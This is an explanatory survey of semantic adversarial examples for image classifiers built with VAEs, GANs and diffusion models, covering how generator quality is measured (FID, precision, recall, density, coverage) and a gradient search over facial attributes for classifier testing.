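# Semantic adversarial examples made with generative image models, and how they depend on the generator's quality

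## What a semantic adversarial example is and what the generator contributes

A semantic adversarial example is an image in which someone has changed a meaningful feature, such as hair colour, age or the weather, until an image classifier mislabels the image, although a person would still give it the original label. Researchers make these images to test classifiers, and most use a generative image model, which is a neural network that has learned to produce new pictures, for example of faces, from many existing ones.

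In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to sort faces into "male" and "female", and it was right on 99.7% of its test images. They then passed a picture of a woman through a generative model with a single control, for eyeglasses, and adjusted the control until the classifier's output changed to "male". Glasses have no bearing on the wearer's sex, and a person still sees a woman in the new picture. The target classifier is the model under test, the generator is the model that adds the glasses, and an attribute is a feature that people can name, such as glasses.

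The case rests on the assumption that the generator added only glasses. If it also made the jaw heavier or smeared the skin around the eyes, the classifier's output would still change, but the tester would have learned much less about glasses. Most of the difficulty of this kind of testing starts with unintended changes like these.

### From small pixel changes to changes of meaning

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The attacker can be someone testing their own classifier. Much of the literature has used a narrower sense. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they took a correctly classified image $x$ and looked for the smallest change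 $r$ that would push it into a wrong class $l$. They sought to minimise $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, where $f$ is the classifier and every pixel stays within its legal range. The changed images looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled several of them "ostrich".

The best-known version caps each pixel separately, so that no pixel may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for it. With $J$ as the classifier's training loss, they add

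$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

to the image, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, $\epsilon = 0.007$ was enough, a step about as large as the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. Their explanation of why so little suffices is arithmetic: in a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the small changes add up to $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels although no single pixel has moved far.

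When an adversarial change to a photo of a panda is pixel-bounded and too small to see, the original label is still correct. A semantic change, such as adding glasses to a face, alters many pixels by a lot, so the original label isn't guaranteed to stay correct.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) dropped the limit. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look legitimate to people and $o(x)$ the label that people give to $x$. An unrestricted adversarial example is any $x$ in $\mathcal{O}$ with $o(x) \neq f(x)$. Because the definition contains no original image and no $\epsilon$, it includes every ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, as well as every pixel-bounded example. Finding $o(x)$ now requires asking people to label the image.

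The term "unrestricted" covers quite different tasks. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are allowed to do, from making changes no human could detect to submitting any input at all. Adding glasses to a given photograph is an example of their "content-preserving perturbation", in which the attacker is given a starting image and may change anything as long as the result clearly shows the same person. Generating a handwritten 9 from scratch is closer to their "content-constrained input", which allows any image of a 9.

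Hosseini and Poovendran introduced the term "semantic adversarial examples" in their 2018 paper *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, which used no generator. They shifted the hue and saturation of a whole image while keeping its brightness, and tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image until the classifier made a mistake. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a standard network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a second network, trained to withstand pixel-bounded attacks, fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so that training gave it little protection against colour shifts. They required that people see the same object before and after the shift, but they illustrated this with sample images and did not measure it with human raters.

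A colour shift gives the tester two numbers to vary. A generator gives access to nearly everything else, and Joshi and colleagues write the result as

$$x' = G(x, a),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $x$ the original image and $a$ the attribute vector, a list with one number per attribute. For facial hair, say, a value of zero or below means none and a positive value means some. They count an attack as successful when $f(x') \neq f(x)$. No person appears in that formula, and taken literally it has an odd consequence: with only two classes, if the classifier was wrong about $x$, a changed answer is a correction. A usable definition therefore has to bring back the human label, as Song's does.

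Joshi and colleagues want $G$ to reproduce the parts of the image that the edit leaves alone and to change each attribute independently. The second property is called disentanglement, and they concede that attributes are often hard to decouple. Failure to achieve the first is called reconstruction error. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) explain that $G$ should return $x$ when the requested attributes equal the existing ones. In practice it does not, so they added a correction step to reduce the error. Every edited image therefore contains some reconstruction error as well as the edit, and the classifier may be reacting to either.

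### How a generator turns numbers into a picture

This field uses three families of generators, all of which produce an image from a latent code, a list of numbers usually shorter than the list of pixels. A small change to the code alters what people would call the image's style, pose or colour.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training minimises the difference between the original and decoded images plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that pulls the codes towards a simple distribution such as the standard normal. The encoder also adds randomness to each code during training, so neighbouring codes decode to similar images. To generate a new image, one picks a code and runs the decoder. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking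 Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used codes of 400 numbers for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The encoder is useful for testing because it lets the tester start from a real image whose label is known. VAE images tend to be less realistic than those from the other two families of generator.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks: a generator, which maps a random code to an image, and a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. Training alternates between improving the discriminator at separating real images from generated ones and improving the generator at producing images that score as real. After training, only the generator is needed to make images. Maryam and colleagues' GAN for digits takes a code of 100 numbers. A plain GAN has no encoder, so it has no direct way to compute a code for a given photograph. GANs are also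 prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a limited part of the variety in its training data.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Training adds noise to an image over many steps until almost nothing else is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, the model starts from random noise, which serves as the latent code, and runs the learned reversal. Stable Diffusion, which Maryam and colleagues used, runs the reversal on a compressed version of the image (16,384 numbers in their set-up), and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Diffusion models train more stably than GANs and resist mode collapse better, but they are slow. Generating one digit took about a second, compared with less than a millisecond for the VAE or the GAN, which matters when a search needs thousands of images.

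A conditional generator takes an additional input that steers the image. This input may be a class label, as in Song and colleagues' GAN, which is trained alongside an auxiliary classifier that penalises images not recognisable as the requested class. It may also be an attribute vector, as with the glasses, a layout, which Qiu and colleagues use to place an extra car in a street scene, or a text prompt. In Stable Diffusion, a setting called the guidance scale controls how closely images follow the prompt, and higher values give closer adherence but less variety. Conditioning gives the tester an intended label to check the classifier's output against, which an image generated from a random code alone lacks. (Maryam and colleagues' VAEs are unconditional and use the label of the image given to the encoder.) The intended label can still be wrong, because the image may not show what was requested.

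The history of the attacks follows that of the generators fairly closely. Pixel-bounded attacks came first, in 2013 and 2014, and needed no generator. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) moved the search into the latent space of a GAN. In 2018 Song and colleagues published their definition, and Brown, Carlini and colleagues, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), independently used the same name for a contest in which attackers could submit any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle. Joshi's and Qiu's groups followed with attribute editing in 2019, and attacks began using diffusion models in about 2023. By late 2025, *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) could use three diffusion-based methods as baselines and run them on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Work on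 pixel-bounded attacks has continued, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by a small distance from the original.

### What the tester can see of the classifier

The search method depends on how much access the tester has to the target classifier. Joshi and colleagues work in the white-box setting, where the tester knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. They compute the classifier's loss on the edited image and trace its gradient back through the classifier and then the generator to the attribute vector. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the glasses control. This requires a generator that allows gradient computations too.

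In the black-box setting, the tester can only submit images and see the classifier's output, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. The 2017 GAN method needs only the predicted label. It trains an extra network, the inverter, to find a code for the original image, then draws random codes from a thin shell around that code, generates their images and queries the classifier. If no label changes, it widens the shell and repeats the search. Once some codes change the label, it returns the one nearest the original code. Maryam and colleagues' search falls between the black-box and white-box settings because it uses the classifier's confidence in each class but no gradients. In either setting, a tester may accept any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or require a particular one (a targeted attack).

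### When a misclassified image counts as a failure

An image counts as a confirmed failure only if it meets three conditions. The target classifier must misclassify it, people must accept it as belonging to the domain under test (it is valid), and people must still give it the label it was meant to have (it is label-preserving).

Maryam and colleagues illustrate the difference with three images that started out as a handwritten 9, all of which a digit classifier labelled as something else. People still read the first as a 9, so the classifier is wrong. The second now clearly shows a different digit. The classifier may well have labelled that digit correctly, so counting its answer as an error could penalize a correct label. The third is a tangle of strokes that nobody would take for a digit. The classifier must still output a digit, but there is no correct one to compare it with.

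Asking human raters which digit an image shows, if any, can settle both its validity and its label. Many images can fail this check. In the same study, each generator supplied 100 starting images of digits, and the search ran from those the classifier got right. The counts below are for the larger of two search steps.

| Generator | Misclassified | Also judged valid | Also label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
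| VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| Diffusion model | 87 | 35 | 12 |

The attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a misclassification before anyone checks the images, was 97% for the GAN and 100% for the other two. The diffusion model therefore ties for first on this measure, but it comes last on confirmed failures, with 12 out of 87. An image counted as valid only when both of its raters agreed, so some of the missing 52 are disputes rather than clear rejects. Maryam and colleagues suspect that this diffusion model, which was originally trained on colour images, adapted poorly to grey digits. They suggest this to explain why it had fewer usable starting images, and it would also be consistent with the low number of confirmed failures.

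Other authors use different criteria. Brown and colleagues require every judge to agree on the label and the classifier to be confidently wrong, and they exclude ambiguous images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, add that raters should not find the image noticeably more "modified" than the originals, and none of the six attacks they tested met that standard. This standard is stricter than validity, because a face with slightly odd glasses can look edited and still clearly be a face.

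### False alarms and hidden failures

Song and colleagues describe an ideal generator that, run over all codes and labels, would produce exactly the set of legitimate images, each with the label people would give it. Such a generator could in principle be used to list every unrestricted adversarial example of a classifier without human checks. Real generators fall short of this ideal in two ways.

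Generators sometimes produce images with no real counterpart, such as a tangle of strokes, a face with smeared skin, or a "9" that is really another digit. A classifier's error on one of these is a false alarm. A few bad images might hardly matter in a random sample if most of the generator's output looks fine, but a search for misclassifications keeps whatever the classifier gets wrong, including these false alarms. A classifier trained on nothing like a malformed digit can't be relied on to label one correctly. Bad images don't always cause errors, though, and Joshi and colleagues show faces with severe artefacts that their classifier still labelled correctly.

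The generator also cannot produce some real images, so the test misses any classifier failures on them. A generator whose only control is for glasses cannot be used to test hats, and one with mode collapse leaves out whole regions of its training data. Maryam and colleagues adapted their diffusion model to just two ImageNet classes, pizza and teddy bear, so their ImageNet results for that model don't cover the other 998. A weak search also misses failures. Their VAE search for digits found 99 misclassifications, but only 4 when the initial step was ten times smaller.

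False alarms and hidden failures call for different remedies. People can catch a false alarm by looking at the image, but they can't inspect images that were never made, so a test that finds no failures supports a claim only about the part of the domain that the generator can reach. False alarms depend on the generator's accuracy (how far its images look real and show what was requested), while hidden failures depend on its coverage (the share of real variation it can produce). Improving either accuracy or coverage can worsen the other. For example, Maryam and colleagues keep their images realistic by confining the latent codes to the range of values seen during the generator's training, which also excludes any realistic but unusual image whose code lies outside that range.

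## Choosing a generator and measuring its accuracy and coverage

A tester should measure the generator's accuracy and coverage before searching for adversarial examples, because the misclassified images that the search keeps are a poor sample of the generator's normal output. Some measures apply to a single edited image, while others compare many generated images with many real ones, which must come from the domain under test.

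### Measuring a single edit

Every edited image contains some reconstruction error, so it makes sense to measure that first. The tester passes real images through the generator without editing them and compares the copies with the originals, pixel by pixel or in the features of a trained network. It also helps to run the target classifier on the copies. If 4% of its labels change without any edit, an attack success rate of 6% is weak evidence that the edits fooled the classifier.

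Copies of photographs can look good but lack detail that classifiers use. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) passed photographs through the autoencoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses to compress and restore images. They trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the copies and tested it on untouched photographs. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. When they filtered the images to keep only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

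With a GAN, which has no encoder, a bad copy is ambiguous: either the generator can't draw the image or the tester has failed to find the right latent code. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, separated the two by trying their inversion methods on images that the GAN itself had made, for which a perfect code must exist. Ordinary gradient search over the code failed this check on a 15-layer GAN, so its errors on photographs would have proved nothing. They then cut the generator $G$ in two and searched for an input to the later layers only, $G_f$. Anything $G$ can draw, $G_f$ can draw as well, so an object that $G_f$ can't reproduce is also out of reach of $G$. This easier search recovered the GAN's own images with an accuracy above 99%. (The inference runs one way only. A good copy from $G_f$ doesn't show that the whole generator could have made it.)

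The success rate of requested edits is the share of edits in which the requested attribute appears. It can be checked automatically for simple transformations of the whole image. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes a method that learns a direction $w$ in latent space such that moving the code by $\alpha w$ matches the result of applying the transformation directly to the image. This check requires a program that can apply the transformation, and for an edit such as "add plausible glasses", the only such program is another generator.

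Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, used a second model as the judge. For each image, a vision-language model gives the probability that it shows, for example, "a metal dining table". The score for "metal" is then

$$S = \text{mean score for metal} - \text{mean score for the other materials},$$

averaged over 30 images per prompt. A negative $S$ means that the generator draws the alternatives more than the attribute in the prompt. Text-to-image models did well on colours. They did badly on negation, and prompts for a bed "without pillows" produced pillows. Some failures are odder: one model drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, and struggled to draw them when it did. The judge has weaknesses too. Teotia and colleagues had to shorten its question to the object and the attribute, because with the full prompt the living room in the background also affected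 the score.

Leakage is the change in attributes that nobody asked to change. One way to measure it is to take a detector $h_b$ for some other attribute $b$, such as age, and compute

$$\text{leakage}_{a \to b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| h_b(x_i') - h_b(\hat{x}_i) \right|,$$

where $x_i'$ is the image after editing attribute $a$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is the unedited copy. Comparing with the copy, not the original, keeps reconstruction error out of the sum. The detector has to score each attribute independently, which is less common than one would hope. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) scored attributes with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, after subtracting the average over the chosen attributes. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, proved that with only two attributes in the list, one score is always the negative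 of the other. A perfect edit that added glasses would then appear to reduce age by the same amount. Their replacement scores each attribute alone, by comparing the image with "a photo of" the attribute and "a photo without" it.

### FID and its limits

The most widely used measure of a whole set of images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features for each set, and computes

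$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. Bad images and missing images both raise it, and the result doesn't reveal which kind of defect caused the rise.

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compared four set-ups of StyleGAN, a GAN for faces. Two had almost the same FID, although one produced good but less varied faces and the other produced faces that were nearly all of low quality. The second would be much less suitable for an adversarial test, because its broken faces would cause many false alarms.

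FID can also give poor scores to images that look fine. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) found that FID rose from 2.47 to 8.69 for near-identical copies of ImageNet photographs, which was worse than the 7.42 of a GAN that generated entirely new images. Computing FID separately for each class doesn't fix this, because the estimate is strongly biased for small samples.

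### Precision, recall and the missing glasses

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measure accuracy and coverage separately. They turn each image into a feature vector $\phi$ with a trained classifier, which gives a set $\Phi_r$ for the real images and an equally large set $\Phi_g$ for the generated ones. Around every vector in a set they draw a ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Together the balls approximate the region that the set occupies. Let $f(\phi,\Phi)=1$ if $\phi$ lies in at least one ball of $\Phi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

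$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi_g\in\Phi_g} f(\phi_g,\Phi_r), \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi_r\in\Phi_r} f(\phi_r,\Phi_g).$$

Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the real region, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the generated region. The measurements used $k=3$, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.

If three of ten real faces have glasses, a generator that draws only realistic faces without glasses can have perfect precision but lower recall. This example assumes that the generator covers the real faces without glasses well, and that the features separate faces with glasses from faces without them. If it generates ten faces, all ten fall in the real region, so precision is 10/10. Seven of the ten real faces fall in the generated region, so recall is 7/10.

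Precision of 10/10 and recall of 7/10 are respectable scores, but this generator cannot be used to test glasses at all. Looking through its pictures does not reveal the gap, because nothing is wrong with any of them. The lower recall shows that some faces are missing, but not which ones. A generator that draws glasses perfectly and omits three of the seven bare faces, perhaps the oldest ones, gets the same two scores.

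FID is even less informative, because it can give the same score to a generator that never produces glasses and one that produces them at the right rate. Suppose the first generator differs from the real faces only in a feature that is 1 for glasses and 0 for none. This feature has mean 0.3 and variance 0.21 in the real faces and zero for both in the generated faces, so the distance is $0.3^2+0.21=0.30$. The second generator would also score about 0.30 if it shifted the mean of an unrelated feature by about 0.55.

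The remedy is to compute recall separately for each attribute the test will use. Here it is 7/7 for bare faces but 0/3 for glasses, so the generator is unsuitable for the test. The same problem occurs with real data. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN, a large GAN that takes class labels as input, had a good FID but very low recall for the ImageNet classes "lemon" and "broccoli". Pictures of lemons vary so little that a generator can miss most of the variation without moving far from the average.

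The 2023 attribute metrics partly address this. Their single-attribute divergence compares how strongly an attribute appears in the training images and in the generated ones. A paired version does the same for combinations of attributes, so it can detect when a generator produces babies with beards. The paired version doesn't measure leakage, however. If most people with glasses in the training set are old, a generator that reproduces that link gets a divergence near zero, even though adding glasses to a face may also make it look older.

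### Density and coverage

Recall counts a real image as covered if it lies inside a ball around any generated image. This makes it vulnerable to outliers, because one malformed image far from the rest gets a very large ball. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) added such outliers to a set of generated faces, and recall rose by more than 11%.

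They draw balls only around the real images. With $N$ real images, $M$ generated images $Y_j$, and $B_i$ as the ball from real image $i$ to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour,

$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[Y_j\in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } Y_j\in B_i].$$

Density replaces precision. It counts how many of the balls around real images contain each generated image, and it can exceed 1. One stray real photograph affects density less than it affects precision. Coverage replaces recall and is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby.

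Naeem and colleagues compared recall and coverage on handwritten digits. They used real digits as a stand-in for generated ones and gradually replaced the other classes with zeros. Recall didn't fall until more than 90% of the set was zeros, while coverage fell steadily. They also compared two samples from the same distribution, for which every measure should be close to 1. Precision was 0.68, recall 0.67, density 1.06 and coverage 0.97, so a recall of 0.67 can occur even when nothing is missing. It is therefore worth computing any measure once between two halves of the real images, to learn what a perfect generator would score.

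Coverage can miss a generator's failure to produce a rare attribute. In the ten-face example with $k=3$, the ball around a face with glasses reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Only two other faces have glasses, so the ball must extend to a bare face, and a generated bare face may well fall inside. Coverage could then be 10/10 even if the generator never produces glasses. At the recommended setting of $k=5$ and 10,000 images, this can happen with any attribute that appears in five images or fewer.

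Later work has found more problems. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the sample grows, and *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example showing that outliers in the real data can still inflate it. *Position* (2025) put fidelity and diversity metrics through simple sanity checks with fixed pass marks, and every metric failed many of them. The measures still have some use, but a difference of a few points between two generators is weak evidence that one is better.

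The features used to compare images matter at least as much as the metric's formula. Naeem and colleagues measured a GAN's good-looking digits with features learned from ImageNet photographs and got a density of 0.047. With features from a randomly initialised network, they got 0.491. For digits, scans and other images unlike ordinary photographs, the standard ImageNet features can give a good generator a low score.

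### Training a classifier on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals proposed a more practical test. They replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on these images, and measured its accuracy on real photographs. They called this the classification accuracy score. If the generator has captured the real classes, a classifier trained only on generated images should do about as well as one trained on photographs.

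In 2019, classifiers trained on generated images were much less accurate on real images than those trained on photographs. Accuracy was 73.09% with photographs, 54.83% with images from VQ-VAE-2, a relative of the VAE, and 42.65% with images from BigGAN-deep. Yet BigGAN-deep had the better FID, where lower is better, at 11.78 compared with 38.05 for VQ-VAE-2. The classifier's accuracy can also be measured for each class, and these results are the most useful to a tester. For hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas, the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images got none of the real test images right.

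A good score doesn't rule out false alarms. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could score as well as real data even if it produced realistic images only part of the time and pure noise the rest, because the noise might not affect what the classifier learns about photographs. A generator that had memorised its training set would also score as well as real data. The score is also measured by class, so to apply it to glasses, the tester would have to train a glasses detector on generated faces and test it on real ones.

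The same experiments also tested truncation, which restricts the latent codes to keep images realistic. Accuracy on real photographs dropped to 5.11% with the tightest limit, compared with 42.65% at the best setting. Truncation doesn't always improve the images, either. When Naeem and colleagues truncated the codes of a VAE for digits, coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291 and density did not change. Testers who restrict the codes in a search should therefore use coverage figures measured under the same limit.

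### What GANs leave out

A mode is a cluster of similar images, such as faces with glasses. In mode collapse, a GAN misses some modes even when, as *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) notes, examples of them appear throughout the training data. This happens easily because the generator learns only from the discriminator's scores on the images it produces. If it produces only faces without glasses and the discriminator scores them as real, no term in the generator's loss refers to the missing faces with glasses. The discriminator can lower its scores for faces without glasses once there are too many of them, but this indirect pressure often fails. A VAE has to reconstruct every training image, so leaving out glasses directly increases its loss.

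Bau and colleagues looked for the gaps by comparing the area each type of object covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes. They measured the areas with a segmentation network, which gives each pixel one of 336 object labels. A GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. They also applied FID's formula to the object areas to summarize the differences in one number. For bedrooms, the oldest GAN they tested scored 428.4, a later one 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6, while two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57. The gaps were shrinking by 2019, but StyleGAN still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

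The generator left the objects out entirely instead of smearing or distorting them. When Bau and colleagues had the church GAN reconstruct a photograph with a large figure in front of the building, the copy showed the church without the figure. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the GAN omitted people even though they are more common than fountains in the church photographs. They suggest that GANs skip what is hard to draw, but leave open why.

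### Whether newer generators are better for testing

Text-to-image diffusion models produce much better-looking images than they did when Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in 2022, but a newer model may not give a better test. Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated Ravuri and Vinyals' experiment with thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each model's images and tested it on the real validation images of the same classes. The table shows the ten models that use the full number of denoising steps. The last column gives each classifier's accuracy on new images from the same generator as its training images.

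| Training images from | Year | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
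| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

No newer model comes near the 2022 model, and the most recent one is last by a wide margin. But the decline is not quite as consistent as Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe, because Stable Diffusion 3.0 beats both 2023 models and Lumina beats the older Flux-dev. Five of the models ranked in much the same order when the researchers trained object detectors instead of classifiers.

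Their main explanation is that newer models produce a narrow range of attractive pictures. Given only a class name, these models tend to put the object in the centre, in full view, against a plain or blurred background. The last column of the table fits this explanation, because Qwen's pictures are so uniform that a classifier learns to sort them almost perfectly but learns very little about photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured density and coverage, and generators with lower density and higher coverage tended to give better accuracy on real images. Texture is a further cause, as classifiers that saw only small patches had a much larger gap to real data than classifiers that saw only shapes.

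Low coverage is not the only defect that lowers the score. Wrong textures lower it even if the generator draws every kind of scene, and so do images that don't show the requested class. Low coverage is probably the main cause here, because classifiers trained on real photographs did comparatively well on the generated images, which suggests that most of them are recognisable. However, the score only reflects coverage when the prompt is a bare class name, and a tester searching for adversarial examples can use more detailed prompts to request a wider range of images.

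Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training image in two or three sentences, then used the descriptions as prompts instead of class names. Accuracy on real images rose, most of all for models that had done badly with class names, but texture hardly improved. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on density, but its results section reports clearly higher coverage. Part of the added variety came from the real photographs the descriptions were based on.

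Teotia and colleagues used 30 everyday objects to measure default variety and the ability to produce a requested attribute separately. They scored default variety as 1 minus the average magnitude of $S$ for prompts that name no attribute, so a model that always draws wooden tables scores low. They scored the ability to produce a requested attribute as the average $S$ for prompts that name one.

| Model | Parameters | Default variety | Delivery on request |
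|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The larger and newer models produce less variety by default and deliver more of what the prompt requests, although the differences are small and the largest model does not have the highest delivery. Raising the guidance scale within a single model from 2.0 to 7.5 had the same effect, lowering default variety from 0.839 to 0.802 and raising delivery from 0.261 to 0.315. Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran their models at 2.0, which favours variety, so high guidance does not explain the narrow range of pictures.

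Stable Diffusion 1.5 looks like a better choice than most of its successors for a test that generates random images from a class name. A newer model is probably better for a test that requests particular attributes, provided that the tester specifies the variation in the prompts and checks that it appears in the images. Neither study includes a model released after August 2025, and both use everyday objects, so they don't establish which generator is better for faces or scans.

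### Choosing between a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model

The choice of generator depends most on the available data. If the tester has only a few thousand images from a specialised domain, a pretrained text-to-image model may not have been trained on anything like them, so the obvious first choice is a small VAE or GAN trained on the domain. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) found evidence for the common belief that VAEs produce worse images than GANs but are less prone to mode collapse. A VAE therefore tends to produce more false alarms, while a GAN tends to leave more failures undetected. This favours the VAE if the tester can afford human raters to filter out the false alarms.

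Training the generator on the same images as the target classifier produces few tests of the cases where the classifier is most likely to fail. Teotia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the attributes in a model's training images and those it draws by default. If glasses are rare in the shared training set, the classifier will have learned from few examples of them, and the generator will seldom draw them. A pretrained diffusion model, or extra training images for the generator alone, can help.

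The diffusion model clearly needs more computing time. At the speed Maryam and colleagues measured, it takes nearly three hours to search over 10,000 digits. Distilled "turbo" versions need about four denoising steps instead of 50, but their images seem to be less varied. In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on real images dropped from 30.5% for SDXL to 10.3% for its turbo version, and from 28.2% for the large Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 15.0% for its turbo version.

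Access to the generator's gradients matters if the tester wants to steer the search with the classifier's loss. In a VAE or a GAN, the gradient passes through one run of one network. In a diffusion model, it has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. A web service usually doesn't provide gradients, so the tester can only change the prompt and look at the resulting images.

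The generator's controls should suit the attribute being tested. For one well-defined attribute with many labelled examples, such as glasses, a generator conditioned on attribute labels is easier to measure than one that takes free text. Text prompts are far more flexible and can describe things nobody has labelled, such as fog on a wet road. But "without" is among the requests that text-to-image models handle worst, so a tester who wants faces without glasses should describe what the image should contain.

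## Searching over the attributes of a given image

One way to search for failures is to change the named attributes of a real photograph until the target classifier errs. Two methods from 2019 introduced this approach. Joshi and colleagues search over a short list of numbers, one per attribute. Qiu and colleagues edit a single attribute, then search over several hundred thousand numbers that control how the generator blends the original and edited faces. The larger search succeeds far more often, but it is much less clear that the attribute contributes to its success.

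### Following the gradient to the attribute vector

Joshi and colleagues mainly use a Fader Network as their conditional generator. Like a VAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its decoder takes an attribute vector along with the latent code. A discriminator is trained to predict the attribute from the code, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. If the code doesn't contain information about glasses, the decoder has to get it from the attribute vector, so changing the vector should add or remove them. Their other generator, AttGAN, relies on a classifier during training to check whether the redrawn face shows the requested attributes, and isn't trained to keep attributes out of the code.

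The search also needs a loss that falls as the classifier approaches a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven losses for pixel attacks, and Joshi and colleagues adapted the one they settled on. Let $Z_t(x')$ be the classifier's score for class $t$ and $y$ the original label. For an untargeted attack, the loss is

$$L(a)=\max\Bigl(0,\; Z_y(x')-\max_{t\neq y} Z_t(x')\Bigr), \qquad x'=G(x,a).$$

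The loss measures how far the original label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. A pixel attack combines a loss like this with a penalty or a cap on the distance from the original image. The attribute search limits the attribute values instead.

The loop runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a latent code, and the attribute vector $a$ starts from the original face's values.
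2. The decoder draws $x'$ from the code and $a$, and the classifier labels it.
3. If the label has changed, the search stops and returns $x'$.
4. Otherwise, the gradient of $L$ passes back through the classifier and the decoder to $a$. Both networks stay fixed.
5. The optimiser, Adam, moves $a$ a small step with a learning rate of 0.01. A limit keeps every value between −3 and 3, and the loop returns to step 2 until it runs out of iterations.

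Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, so moving a control by one unit takes about 100 rounds. With a single attribute, a tester doesn't really need the gradient, because 61 images cover the range from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and show at what strength the label flips and whether it flips back. With three attributes, the same grid would take 226,981 images per face, so the gradient becomes worth using.

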